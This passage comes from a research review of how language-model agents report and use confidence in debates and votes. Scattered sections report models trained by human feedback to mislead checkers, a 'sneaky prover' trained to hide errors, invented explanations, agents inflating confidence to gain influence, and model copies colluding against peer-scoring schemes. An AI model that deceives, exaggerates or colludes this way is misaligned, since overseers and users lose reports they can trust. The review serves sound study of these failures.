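Lin and colleagues also tested whether the agents' forecasts separated successes from failures better than a formula based only on the number of steps taken. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance, the formula scored 0.76 for Qwen3.5-9B's runs in ALFWorld, while the agent's own forecasts scored 0.53. For Llama, the formula scored 0.77 and the forecasts scored 0.29, so a listener would have done better to reverse Llama's forecasts. On HotpotQA, however, Gemini's forecasts did better than the formula. Whether an agent's confidence gives a listener new information therefore depends on the model and the task.

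Correcting the forecasts against past results doesn't solve this. When Lin and colleagues corrected Llama's forecasts this way, the calibration error fell almost to zero because nearly every forecast ended up with the same value. Like Agent A's forecasts in the earlier example, the corrected forecasts were useless for choosing which runs to check.

The two models tested on ALFWorld made their first mistake, on average, a fifth to a third of the way through a run, and their stated confidence in the mistaken action was about 85%. At most 10% of the runs with a mistake succeeded. Both models are small, and Lin and colleagues warn against generalising from the few configurations they tested.

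A much stronger model was also overconfident on harder work, but it was better at ranking problems by its chance of settling them. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 geometry conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Removing those that were already solved or badly stated left 87. The model's average forecast for these was 61.7%, but it settled 10.3%. Its forecasts had a discrimination of 0.71. It settled 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70.

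Selecting the highest-rated problems probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because even an unbiased forecaster makes some estimates that are too high, and these are overrepresented among its highest ratings. The discrimination figure is also uncertain, because it is based on only nine successes. Forecasts like these could still help a coordinator choose what to try first, but they would be badly misleading as voting weights.

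### Rewarding calibrated confidence

The usual way to train a reasoning model is to reward it with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as knowledge, and confidence earns nothing. Damani and colleagues changed the reward to

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, reporting 60% earns 0.36 on average, while reporting 99% earns 0.21. In general, an honest report earns p², where p is the chance of being right, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Rewarding calibration alone wouldn't achieve that, because a model could earn full marks by deliberately giving wrong answers with zero confidence.

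They trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing some of the articles needed to answer them. They then tested it on six unfamiliar sets of questions covering trivia, common sense, mathematics and science. The table compares the result with other signals taken from the same model after ordinary training. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bands of confidence, so Agent B in the earlier example would score 0.35.

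| Signal | Discrimination, familiar | Calibration error, familiar | Discrimination, unfamiliar | Calibration error, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, ordinary training | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Second model trained to judge the answers | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Stated confidence, calibration reward | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

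The new reward hardly changed accuracy on familiar questions (62.1%, compared with 63.0% under ordinary training). After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence did not help predict which answers were right, although its token probabilities did. The probe was well calibrated only on the kind of question it was trained on.

The gain from the calibration reward only partly carried over to unfamiliar tasks. The model's confidence still tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but it differed from accuracy by an average of 21 points. That is a large gap for a group that weights votes by confidence. In the software review, raising the approvers' confidence from 80% to 82% reversed the decision. Damani and colleagues also found that the trained model could still be highly confident in two contradictory answers to the same question.

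Later work has looked for the cause of the remaining error. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this kind of training learns only from confidence values that the model already produces, so a model that always writes 90% or 95% gets no feedback on 40%. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that even after calibration training, models tend to state the same few confidence values for both right and wrong answers. It proposes reading confidence from the model as a continuous quantity, which training can adjust directly, instead of having the model write a number.

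### Do self-reports reflect internal states?

A model can give calibrated confidence scores without introspection. It could learn that questions about the fifth word of a chapter are hard, for example, but anyone reading the question could make the same estimate. An agent's self-report adds to what its peers can estimate themselves only if the agent has information about its own answer that they lack.

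In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues tested whether a language model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, then trained a second model on the first one's behaviour. On simple tasks, the first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model could, but this advantage disappeared on more complex tasks.

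In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the activation pattern for a known concept to a model's internal states while it processed unrelated text, then asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, among the best performers, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings. So some self-reports depend on internal states, but most attempts failed, and neither experiment tested whether a model knows that its answer is right.

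A model's stated reasoning can also differ from the process that produced its answer. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that when a feature of the prompt swayed a model's answer, the written reasoning could omit that feature and give a plausible justification instead. Researchers using probes have also found signs of coming errors in a model's activations before anything wrong appears in its text, so the activations hold information that the model's reports leave out.

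In Damani and colleagues' tests on familiar questions, the second model, which judged answers from outside, separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the trained model's own confidence did (0.66 against 0.69). The gap was wider on unfamiliar questions (0.58 against 0.68). The two were judging different sets of answers, so the comparison is imperfect, but it hints that self-reports are most useful where peers have no experience of the task.

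### Clear, persuasive and checkable

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. Training can increase this misplaced confidence. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that training models on human approval made them better at convincing people who had only a few minutes to check, but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long passages and 18.3% on programming problems.

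Both studies measured human readers, and agents may respond differently to length. But an agent has no obvious protection against a well-written mistake. In a case Sánchez describes, a model working on a real assignment combined accurate tables of figures with invented explanations. An agent that checked a few figures would have found them correct and might have accepted the explanations too. This is only one case, so it can't show how often models do this.

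Clarity helps when it makes a claim easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI based a training method on this idea in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using school mathematics problems. They had found that rewarding a model only for right answers could make its solutions harder to follow. So they trained a small model, the verifier, to judge whether a solution was right, and a larger one, the prover, in two roles. They rewarded the "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and the "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. They then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the cycle.

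Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate, though not as accurate as a model trained for correctness alone. People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, which were readable and so easier to check. But they got worse at judging solutions from the sneaky prover, which was trained to deceive and learned to make its errors harder to spot. A listener who doesn't know which kind of prover wrote a message therefore can't rely on its clarity alone to judge whether it is right.

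A formal proof removes most of that risk, because a program can check every step. Khaitan and colleagues required one for each conjecture that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra claimed to have settled. Two of its eleven answers solved the questions as written but not the intended problems, because the written questions left out some conditions. The researchers excluded both. Some of the other proofs assumed certain geometric facts because the proof software couldn't yet express them. People still had to decide whether the verified reasoning was about the right claim.

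For work without formal proofs, Sánchez proposes that each claim carry a "receipt", a link to the specific evidence behind it. Another party can follow a receipt without access to the model, though it doesn't explain why the model gave its answer. He has not yet tested whether receipts make answers more accurate. In the software review, the objector's message about line 214 already works like a receipt. The approvers can open the file, try a path outside the project folder and see whether the program returns its contents, without first deciding how far to trust the objector's 95% confidence.

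## Do language models decide better together when they share their confidence?

Agents can debate a claim that is harder to test than the objection about line 214. Each agent answers a question alone, reads the other agents' answers and reasons, and then answers again. The debate usually lasts two to five rounds, and then a program takes the most common answer. Du and colleagues introduced debate between language models in 2023, hoping that agents would catch one another's mistakes.

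In a debate, an agent can consider a peer's confidence when deciding whether to change its own answer, and the program that picks the final answer can give confident agents more weight. The log-odds rule applies only to the final weighting.

### Plain debate against a majority vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested whether debate adds anything to voting. They put seven sets of questions, on subjects such as arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense, to groups of five agents that all ran on the same small model. The majority vote used only the agents' first answers. In one form of debate, every agent read all the answers from the previous round. In another, a central agent combined the answers in each round, much as a coordinator would. The average accuracies were:

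| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote of five | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate among all five, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate among all five, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Debate through a central agent, five rounds | 66.7% | 56.7% |

The vote did best with both models, and longer debates did worse than short ones. With Qwen, the vote's lead over the two-round debate came entirely from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. On the other six sets, they were nearly level, at 73.2% and 73.4%. With Llama, the vote still led by 2.5 points without arithmetic. Debate takes several times as many model runs as voting and brought no overall gain here, though it was not always worse.

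### Why beliefs stay level on average

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which an agent's belief is a set of counts. Suppose an agent has 3 counts for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one. It believes the right answer with a probability of 3/5, or 60%, and gives that answer 60% of the time. It now reads one answer from a peer with the same belief and adds one count for whatever the peer said. If the peer is right, the agent's belief rises to 4/6. If the peer is wrong, it falls to 3/6. The expected belief is

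0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6

which is where it started. The same holds for any number of answers. With a counts for the right answer, b for the wrong one, and n answers read, each right with probability p = a / (a + b), the expected belief is

(a + np) / (a + b + n) = p

A process like this is called a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value. Individual debates can move towards the truth or away from it, but the gains and losses cancel out on average. Choi and colleagues tracked the agents' mean accuracy from round to round and found that it barely changed.

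The proof assumes that the peers whose answers an agent reads are, on average, exactly as likely to be right as the agent itself. If they are instead right 80% of the time, reading one of their answers raises the agent's expected belief in the correct answer from 60% to 63.3%. By the same arithmetic, a strong agent should expect to get worse when it reads weaker peers' answers. The model also only counts answers, so it leaves out the possibility that an agent spots a mistake in a peer's argument.

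Discussion can make a vote less accurate even when each agent's expected belief stays the same. If five independent agents each have a 60% chance of being right and vote immediately, their vote is right 68.3% of the time. Suppose instead that each agent first reads all five answers, including its own, and adds them to its counts. Each is still right 60% of the time on average, but all five have moved in the same direction, and their vote is right only 66.7% of the time. Voting is less useful here because the discussion has made the agents less independent. On arithmetic, though, Qwen's groups fell to 67% after five rounds, while a single agent scored 81%. Discussion that left expected beliefs unchanged would probably not cause so large a drop, so the debates may have actively led agents away from correct answers.

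Debate would help a great deal if agents kept their right answers and revised only their wrong ones. Choi and colleagues simulated this by using the answer key to prevent any agent that had answered correctly from changing its answer. Qwen's average after five rounds rose by 12 percentage points, to 82.9%. Since real groups don't have the key, they also tried using the majority's answer instead. Under one rule, agents kept any answer that matched the majority's. Under the other, they copied the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both rules improved on plain debate, but neither beat the original vote.

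### When confidence moves the average

Suppose now that an agent adds two counts for a confident answer and one for a hesitant answer. Starting again from 3 counts for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, the effect of reading one answer depends on which answers come with high confidence:

| Answers that count double | Belief after a right answer | Belief after a wrong answer | Expected belief |
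|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Right answers only | 71.4% | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| Wrong answers only | 66.7% | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| All | 71.4% | 42.9% | 60.0% |

If peers express high confidence at random, the expected belief also stays at 60%. Sharing confidence therefore helps the group only if peers tend to be more confident when they are right, and it does as much harm if they tend to be more confident when they are wrong.

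Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, proved a general version of this in the same counting model. The expected belief in the right answer rises over the rounds if confident answers are more likely to be right than hesitant ones. This condition concerns discrimination, so agents that all exaggerate equally could still meet it. But the condition fails on questions like Koriat's misleading ones, where weighting by confidence would pull a group further from the truth.

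### Training agents to state and use confidence

Zhu and colleagues argue that two things can go wrong even when agents exchange confidence scores. The scores may be inaccurate, and the agents reading them may ignore them or give them too much weight. They therefore trained Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to do both jobs. Each agent gave a score from 0 to 10 with its answer, and its reward had one part for being right and another for the score. The part for the score was, apart from scaling,

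z ln w + (1 − z) ln(1 − w)

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and w is the score converted to a probability. A wrong answer costs 0.9 at 60% confidence and 4.6 at 99%. Because the agents earned these rewards while revising their answers in the light of other agents' scores, they could also learn how far to rely on those scores.

The researchers also tried giving debates a more varied start. They sampled ten answers instead of five and chose five that included as many different answers as possible. They tested every method with five agents on six sets of questions. Four resembled the training questions, and the other two, GPQA (graduate-level science) and ARC-Challenge (school science), were new to the agents. The simple averages over the six sets are:

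| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain debate, five rounds | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Majority vote | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Varied start | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Varied start, trained for right answers only | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Trained with confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Varied start, trained with confidence | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Training with confidence beat the majority vote by about one point for Qwen and two and a half for Llama. More than half of each gain came from the two unfamiliar question sets. This is encouraging because a method that had only memorised the style of the training questions would do worst there. Llama's accuracy on GPQA rose from 29.0% to 35.2%.

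Some of this advantage could come from extra training rather than from confidence. The best check is to compare against the version trained to choose the right answer without any reward for confidence. With the same varied start, adding the confidence reward raised Qwen's average by 2.0 points and Llama's by 0.9. The methods' advantage has small exceptions, although Zhu and colleagues call it consistent. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation of a text, Llama trained with confidence scored 68.5%, against 68.6% for the vote. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the version without the confidence reward scored very slightly higher than either version with it.

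This is the best evidence so far that confidence can make debate better than voting. But it comes from only two small models, and the comparison doesn't show whether the agents gained by reporting confidence more accurately or by responding to it better. Each group also consisted of identically trained copies, whereas agents from different companies would not have learned to use the confidence scale in the same way.

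The varied start raised the share of debates in which at least one agent began with the right answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama, but average accuracy was only about one point above the majority vote. One reason may be that choosing different answers discards information about which answer the model gave most often. The small gain also means that groups often failed to choose the right answer even when one of their agents had started with it.

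### Adding confidence without retraining

Most people who build multi-agent systems can't retrain the models, so they have to add confidence through instructions and arithmetic. An early example is ReConcile, which Chen, Saha and Bansal introduced in 2023. It put different language models at a "round table" and asked each for a confidence score. According to Lin and Hooi, ReConcile adjusted all the scores by one fixed rule, which didn't account for differences in the models' reliability.

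Lin and Hooi fitted a separate correction for each model in their own system, ConfMAD. They paired GPT-4o-mini with either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4 and had the two agents take turns over two rounds of debate. In plain debates between GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4, the pair agreed on the right answer less than half the time when only one agent started with it, a problem Lin and Hooi hoped to fix.

Across the two pairs and four sets of questions, plain debate averaged 72.7%. Adding stated confidence raised this to 75.1%, and correcting the scores by Platt scaling, which fits a curve to past results, raised it to 76.3%. Two-thirds of the gain came without any correction. Some of the gain must come from settling disagreements better, because when two agents disagreed, the program picked an answer at random in plain debate but took the more confident agent's answer when confidence was available. The agents'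 own final answers also improved. For example, Llama's accuracy after debate rose from 69.3% to 75.0% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

Uncorrected token probabilities were less helpful. Lin and Hooi examined questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, on which GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 gave different answers with different confidence and one of them was right. The right agent was the more confident in 129 of 212 cases before the debate, but in only 27 of 99 after one round, when choosing the less confident agent would have been far better. With corrected probabilities, the right agent was the more confident in 100 of 174 cases after one round. Final accuracy was 83.5% with corrected probabilities, 80.1% with uncorrected ones and 80.5% when the agents debated without any confidence scores. Platt scaling normally leaves the order of one model's own scores unchanged,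 so its main benefit here was to put the two models on a common scale, which the log-odds rule also needs.

In ConfMAD, agents also received instructions to "PAY SPECIAL ATTENTION" to the scores, on the grounds that they reflected each debater's reliability, and to examine answers with low scores more closely. The instructions did not include advice to question high scores. The agents' reliance on confidence was therefore partly assigned in advance by the person who wrote the instructions.

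Elahi and colleagues ran their own version of ConfMAD and did not find the gain from sharing confidence. They tested 30 pairs of open models on five sets of questions and measured accuracy with a weighted F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. On college-level academic questions, ConfMAD with stated confidence beat the better single agent by 4.4 points, as did plain debate. The other four sets asked, for example, whether a text supported a claim or counted as hate speech. On these, ConfMAD scored 2.8 to 7.3 points below the better single agent, and plain debate scored 3.3 to 8.2 points below. DebUnc, another system that shows agents one another's uncertainty, lost 20.3 points on a set of yes-or-no questions. The test used smaller models and only one round of debate, so it doesn't refute Lin and Hooi's result, but it suggests that the result depends heavily on the task.

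Elahi and colleagues got better results by using confidence to decide when an agent should change its answer. Each agent answers, reads its peer's reasoning, and answers again. The program accepts the new answer only if the agent's confidence has risen by more than a threshold, which the researchers set using separate questions with known answers. It then combines the two agents' accepted answers in log odds. On three of the five sets, the combined answers stayed within one point of the better single agent. On the other two, hate speech and academic questions, they gained 1.6 to 3.4 points. Because the threshold compares an agent's confidence with its own earlier confidence, an agent that always overstates its confidence by the same amount gets no advantage from doing so.

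The method also had to correct for shared evidence. Under the log-odds rule, two agents that are each 80% sure of the same answer are 94% sure together. But these agents had read each other's reasoning, so counting their evidence in full made the pair overconfident. The researchers multiplied the combined log odds by a discount fitted to known results. The best discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65, which would lower the 94% to 86%. For stated confidence, the discount cut the calibration error from 0.112 to 0.063. It didn't change which answer won, but better calibration helps a person or another agent decide whether to act on that answer.

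A group can also decide without using the agents' own confidence. In *Roundtable Policy* (Yao, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a committee of language models graded nine agents on past questions and recorded a score and a margin of uncertainty for each agent in each subject. Another model then read the agents' answers to each new question alongside these records and wrote a combined answer. The table compares this method with others on a set of science questions. Gains are relative to the average single agent, and tokens measure the computation used.

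| Method | Gain | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 5.0% | 4,830 |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 3.7% | 4,830 |
| Plain debate | 11.0% | 14,510 |
| Debate with confidence | 11.4% | 14,620 |
| Graded records | 13.0% | 5,360 |

Confidence made almost no difference to debate here and made the vote slightly worse. It helped more when the agents wrote research proposals, raising the gain from debate from 5.1% to 8.9%, but graded records gave a larger gain of 11.0%. Language models scored all of these answers, so the figures may partly reflect the graders' preferences. Yao and colleagues treat graded records and debate as comparable in accuracy on the science questions, and see lower cost as the clearer advantage of graded records. The method also needs enough history. With only one round of past grades, the combined answers were worse than the average agent's.

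### Agents that stay with a wrong majority

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, used logic puzzles to study how agents respond to one another. Each puzzle has four to nine characters. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and spies may do either. The agents work out each character's type from the characters' statements. In most teams, three agents proposed a full solution, then discussed one character at a time and revised their answers after each discussion.

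Letting agents see one another's confidence scores raised the share of roles they got right by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.7. That is consistent with no effect, but also with a gain of more than five points, so the study doesn't show whether the scores help. The agents' accuracy before the debate predicted success much better.

Debate itself helped far more than in Choi and colleagues' tests. The share of puzzles that groups solved completely rose from 17% to 69% with four characters and from 3% to 36% with eight. This is compatible with the counting model, because many of the teams mixed strong and weak models, and an agent can check a proposed solution against the characters' statements. Before the debate, individual agents solved 35% of the four-character puzzles on average, twice as many as the vote did, as would happen if two weak agents often outvoted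 a strong one. Some of the gain may also have come from going through the puzzle one character at a time, which could also help a single agent, and from a supervising model that broke the tie when the agents couldn't agree.

Stronger agents were better at abandoning a shared mistake. When they started a discussion in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended with the right answer 34.4% of the time and GPT-5 mini 30.0%. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so 3.6% of the time in one team. Wu and colleagues interpret this as pressure from the majority. But an agent in that position is also defending its own first answer, so the figures reflect both conformity and stubbornness. Agents outside a majority also tended to keep their original answers, whether right or wrong.

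These reversals were rare, but they contributed more to final accuracy than any other change Wu and colleagues tracked, especially on the harder puzzles. To be worth adding, confidence scores would have to help in these cases. If two agents share a mistake and both report 90% confidence, their scores make it harder for the third agent to persuade them. Paying attention to the arguments did help. Another model rated the quality of each argument, and agents that followed the highly rated ones reached the right answer more than 90% of the time.

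### Facts that the rest of the group lacks

Sometimes no agent can find the right answer alone because each has only some of the necessary facts. Psychologists study this problem in groups of people using "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts everyone knows favour one option, but the facts that only individual members know favour another. Groups tend to discuss what they all know, and members either don't mention their private facts or don't press them once a consensus has formed.

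Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes such a test for language models. Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as candidates for a job or properties to buy, and then voted. Each model took part in 400 episodes. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, while groups running on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. The other models' groups did worse than the 50% expected from a coin toss because the shared facts favored the worse option. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the difficulty lay in bringing the facts together. A group can fail because an agent never mentions its fact or because the others disregard it, and the final votes don't show which happened.

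Honest confidence scores could make this worse. Suppose the shared facts favour option A by 8 to 1, and each of four agents also knows a different fact that favours option B by 4 to 1. Each agent alone then gives A odds of 2 to 1, so all four truthfully report 67% confidence in A. Multiplying their odds gives 16 to 1 for A, or 94%, but counts the shared facts four times. If the agents pool the facts themselves, the odds for A are 8 to 256, or 32 to 1 in favour of B. Every agent has correctly judged the evidence it holds, and the group is still confidently wrong. To recover the right answer from the scores alone, the group would have to know how much of each agent's evidence the others already had. It is easier for each agent to state its private fact clearly, which is more useful here than giving a precise probability.

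The other agents still have to believe the one that reports the fact. In the software review, the objector may be the only agent that has read the file containing line 214, and the two approvers could take their own agreement as a reason to dismiss the objection. Making agents more willing to accept a lone peer's report would help in such cases. But in a separate test, Anthropic also found that some models relied too much on a source that lied to them, and the same willingness would make those models easier to deceive.

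## What makes an agent report its confidence honestly?

Weighting agents by their reported confidence gives any agent that wants its way a reason to exaggerate. If the objector in the software review worked for a rival company that wanted the release delayed, it would report 95% whether or not it had found a flaw. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a firm that asks job applicants how good they are, and all of them say they are good.

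### When talk is free

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) model a sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't, and a receiver whose action affects them both. They work out how much the receiver can learn when the messages themselves don't directly affect either one's payoff.

Suppose a reviewer knows how risky a change is, and every risk from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The reviewer is slightly too cautious and wants the group to act as if the risk were 10 points higher than it is. If the group believed the reviewer's exact numbers, the reviewer would add 10 points. The group would learn to subtract 10, the reviewer would then add 20, and soon the group could no longer learn the risk from exact numbers.

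A reviewer can still report honestly if its message is less precise. Suppose "low" means a risk below 30% and "high" means a risk above it, and the group acts on the middle of the reported range, 15% or 65%. A reviewer that sees a risk of exactly 30% wants the group to act on 40%, which is halfway between the two, so it has no preference between the messages. It prefers "low" at any lower risk and "high" at any higher one, so it has no reason to lie.

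If b is the gap between what the two sides want, N different messages can keep their meaning only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

With a gap of 2 points (b = 0.02), the reviewer can use five messages. With 10 points it can use two, and with 25 points or more the group learns nothing. Crawford and Sobel also show, under some further assumptions, that the receiver does better when the two sides' preferences are closer. So talk alone may be enough among agents that share a goal, but it fails with an objector that wants a delay regardless of the risk.

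An agent can misreport its confidence without intending to deceive anyone. If people or other models accept confident answers more often, training on their acceptance strengthens whatever produced the confidence, and the gap b then describes what training rewarded.

Agents have less room to exaggerate when their peers can check what they say. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts free talk with another branch of the theory, in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie because listeners can verify their claims. The objector's message about line 214 is close to this second case. The remedies below matter most for claims that peers can't easily check.

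### Charging for error

A proper scoring rule charges for errors in such a way that honesty gives the best expected score. Under the squared-error rule, which Damani and colleagues built into their training reward, an agent that states a probability q of being right loses (q − c)², where c is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the agent really believes the probability is p, it expects to lose

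p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The agent's report q does not affect p(1 − p), and the other term, (q − p)², is zero only if q equals p. An agent that believes 0.6 and reports 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.24. If it reports 0.99 instead, the second term adds (0.99 − 0.6)², or about 0.15, which raises the expected loss to about 0.39.

The squaring is essential. If the penalty were the absolute difference between q and c, the agent would expect to lose 0.48 by reporting 60% and only 0.40 by reporting 100%, so the rule would encourage exaggeration. The logarithmic rule, whose penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also proper and is harsher on overclaiming. Under this rule, the same agent expects to lose 0.67 if it reports 60% and 1.85 if it reports 99%.

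These calculations leave out what the agent gains from influence. Suppose its benefit rises with its stated confidence q at a rate of k, so it minimizes (q − p)² − kq, where p is its actual confidence. Its best report is then p + k/2, capped at 100%. An agent that is 60% confident reports 70% if k is 0.2, and 100% if k is 0.8 or more. If all agents had the same k, a listener could subtract k/2 from any report below 100%, but a report of 100% could reflect many different beliefs. In practice, agents with more at stake exaggerate more, and the listener seldom knows how much each has at stake.

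An agent's influence can also jump as its reported confidence rises. In the earlier group of three, a 60% voter that claims 94% decides every question. The claim adds 0.34², or about 0.12, to its expected loss, so the voter gains by lying if deciding is worth more than that. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, propose multiplying all the scores by enough to outweigh any outside gain up to a chosen limit. Someone then has to guess how large that gain could be. They also warn that a large multiplier can lead reviewers to put in more effort than the review is worth.

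A scoring rule also needs an observable outcome. Miller and colleagues point out that the outcome may be a matter of taste, known only to a few people, or too far off to motivate anyone. It may also depend on the report, so an agent with more influence can be harder to score. An admissions committee member who can veto a candidate can always make the result match her own negative rating. Similarly, if the objector stops the release, no attacker ever tries the code, and the group may never learn whether 95% was reasonable.

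The arithmetic also assumes that agents care only about their average score. *Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians* (Offerman et al., 2009) shows how to correct the reports of people who aren't neutral towards risk. To do the same for a language model, someone would first have to measure how it responds to risk.

### Scoring agents against their peers

When nobody can observe the outcome, Miller and colleagues use another reviewer's report in its place. Each reviewer tells a central program what it found. The program uses that report to forecast what a second reviewer will say, then scores the forecast against the second reviewer's actual report with a proper scoring rule. Because the program makes the forecast, the reviewer never has to state a probability.

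Their numerical example concerns a product of high or low quality, but it fits the software review. Suppose half of all changes are sound, and a reviewer finds no fault in 85% of the sound ones and 45% of the unsound ones. By Bayes' rule, what one reviewer finds changes the forecast for the next:

| First reviewer found | Chance the second finds no fault | Chance the second finds a fault |
|---|---|---|
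| No fault | 71% | 29% |
| A fault | 54% | 46% |

Even a reviewer that has found a fault should expect the second to find none. If the program simply paid for agreement, that reviewer would do better to keep quiet. Under the logarithmic rule, an honest report of the fault has an expected score of

0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 = −0.69

If the reviewer reports no fault instead, the program uses the other row of forecasts, and the expected score falls to

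0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 = −0.75

Honesty is therefore the better choice, provided that the second reviewer is honest too. The incentive to read the file is weaker. When its peers are honest, a reviewer that never opens the file and always reports no fault averages −0.66, while one that reads the file and reports honestly averages −0.63. The program would have to multiply the scores until that small difference made up for the effort of reading.

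The scheme also has a bad equilibrium. If both reviewers always report no fault, each scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, every time, which is much better than the average for honest reports. Neither gains by reporting a fault alone, because that would score ln 0.54, or −0.62. Human reviewers would need some way to coordinate on this, but copies of one model could do it without communicating, since training that leads one copy to report no fault leads them all to. Miller and colleagues suggest choosing the second reviewer at random after the reports are in, looking for suspicious patterns and paying an outside expert to investigate them. The random choice doesn't help against copies, because every pair behaves alike.

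A newer scoring method gives an agent zero if it always gives the same answer. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) had three language models judge whether another model's answers were correct. For each pair of judges, a program counts how often both say "correct" (a), only the first does (b), only the second does (c), and neither does (d). It then computes ad − bc for two separate batches and multiplies the results.

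Suppose two judges both say "correct" on five answers out of ten, both say "wrong" on three, and disagree once in each direction. The product of the agreements minus the product of the disagreements gives a score of 5 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 14. The reward multiplies the scores of two batches, so two batches like this give 196. If the first judge always says "correct", both products are zero and it gets no reward. But if it always reports the opposite of what it believes, each batch scores −14 and the reward is still 196. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this exception. Their method starts the judges close to honest behaviour and limits how far they can move away from it.

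Copies can exploit this score too. Two copies that call an answer correct whenever it is long would always agree, and they would score 625 if each batch had five long answers and five short ones. The proof rules this out by assuming that, once the truth is fixed, one judge's report doesn't help predict another's. Chen and colleagues argue that this assumption holds because the judges run separately, but copies share their mistakes even when they run separately. One of the three judges was the same Qwen model that produced the answers, and another was DeepSeek's adaptation of a Qwen model.

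Over ten rounds, the program adjusted the judges' probabilities towards verdicts that scored higher. Their majority vote reached 87.0% accuracy on ARC-Challenge and 70.7% on MMLU, compared with 82.9% and 62.7% for the best single judge at the start. On GPQA, though, the final vote was right only 22.5% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. These figures measure accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence that the score made the judges more honest.

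In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) score free-form answers. A small model, the "expert", estimates the probability of one agent's answer before and after reading a second agent's answer. The second agent's score is the natural logarithm of the later estimate divided by the earlier one. If its answer raises the estimate from 20% to 50%, it scores ln 2.5, or about 0.92.

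Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B on deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers that an expert model scored high over those it scored low. Most of the lost accuracy returned, although the expert had only about one-sixtieth as many parameters as Llama. They explain that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so it relies more on what it reads, and a misleading answer harms its predictions more.

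The method is far from reliable on single questions. In comparisons between an honest and a deceptive version of the same model, the honest one scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models involved. Average scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80 across areas of mathematics, but at −0.56 for general knowledge. The negative correlation would make sense if popular mistakes are easy to predict, as with Koriat's misleading questions.

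Their theorems cover an agent that deceives alone, not several that collude. In a test with four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, and Mistral-7B as the expert, the honest copies scored higher when only one copy was deceptive, but the deceptive copies scored higher when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, the honest copies mostly kept their advantage. Even so, a method that can fail once half the group is deceptive is risky for copies of one model, because a single flaw in training can affect them all.

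### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

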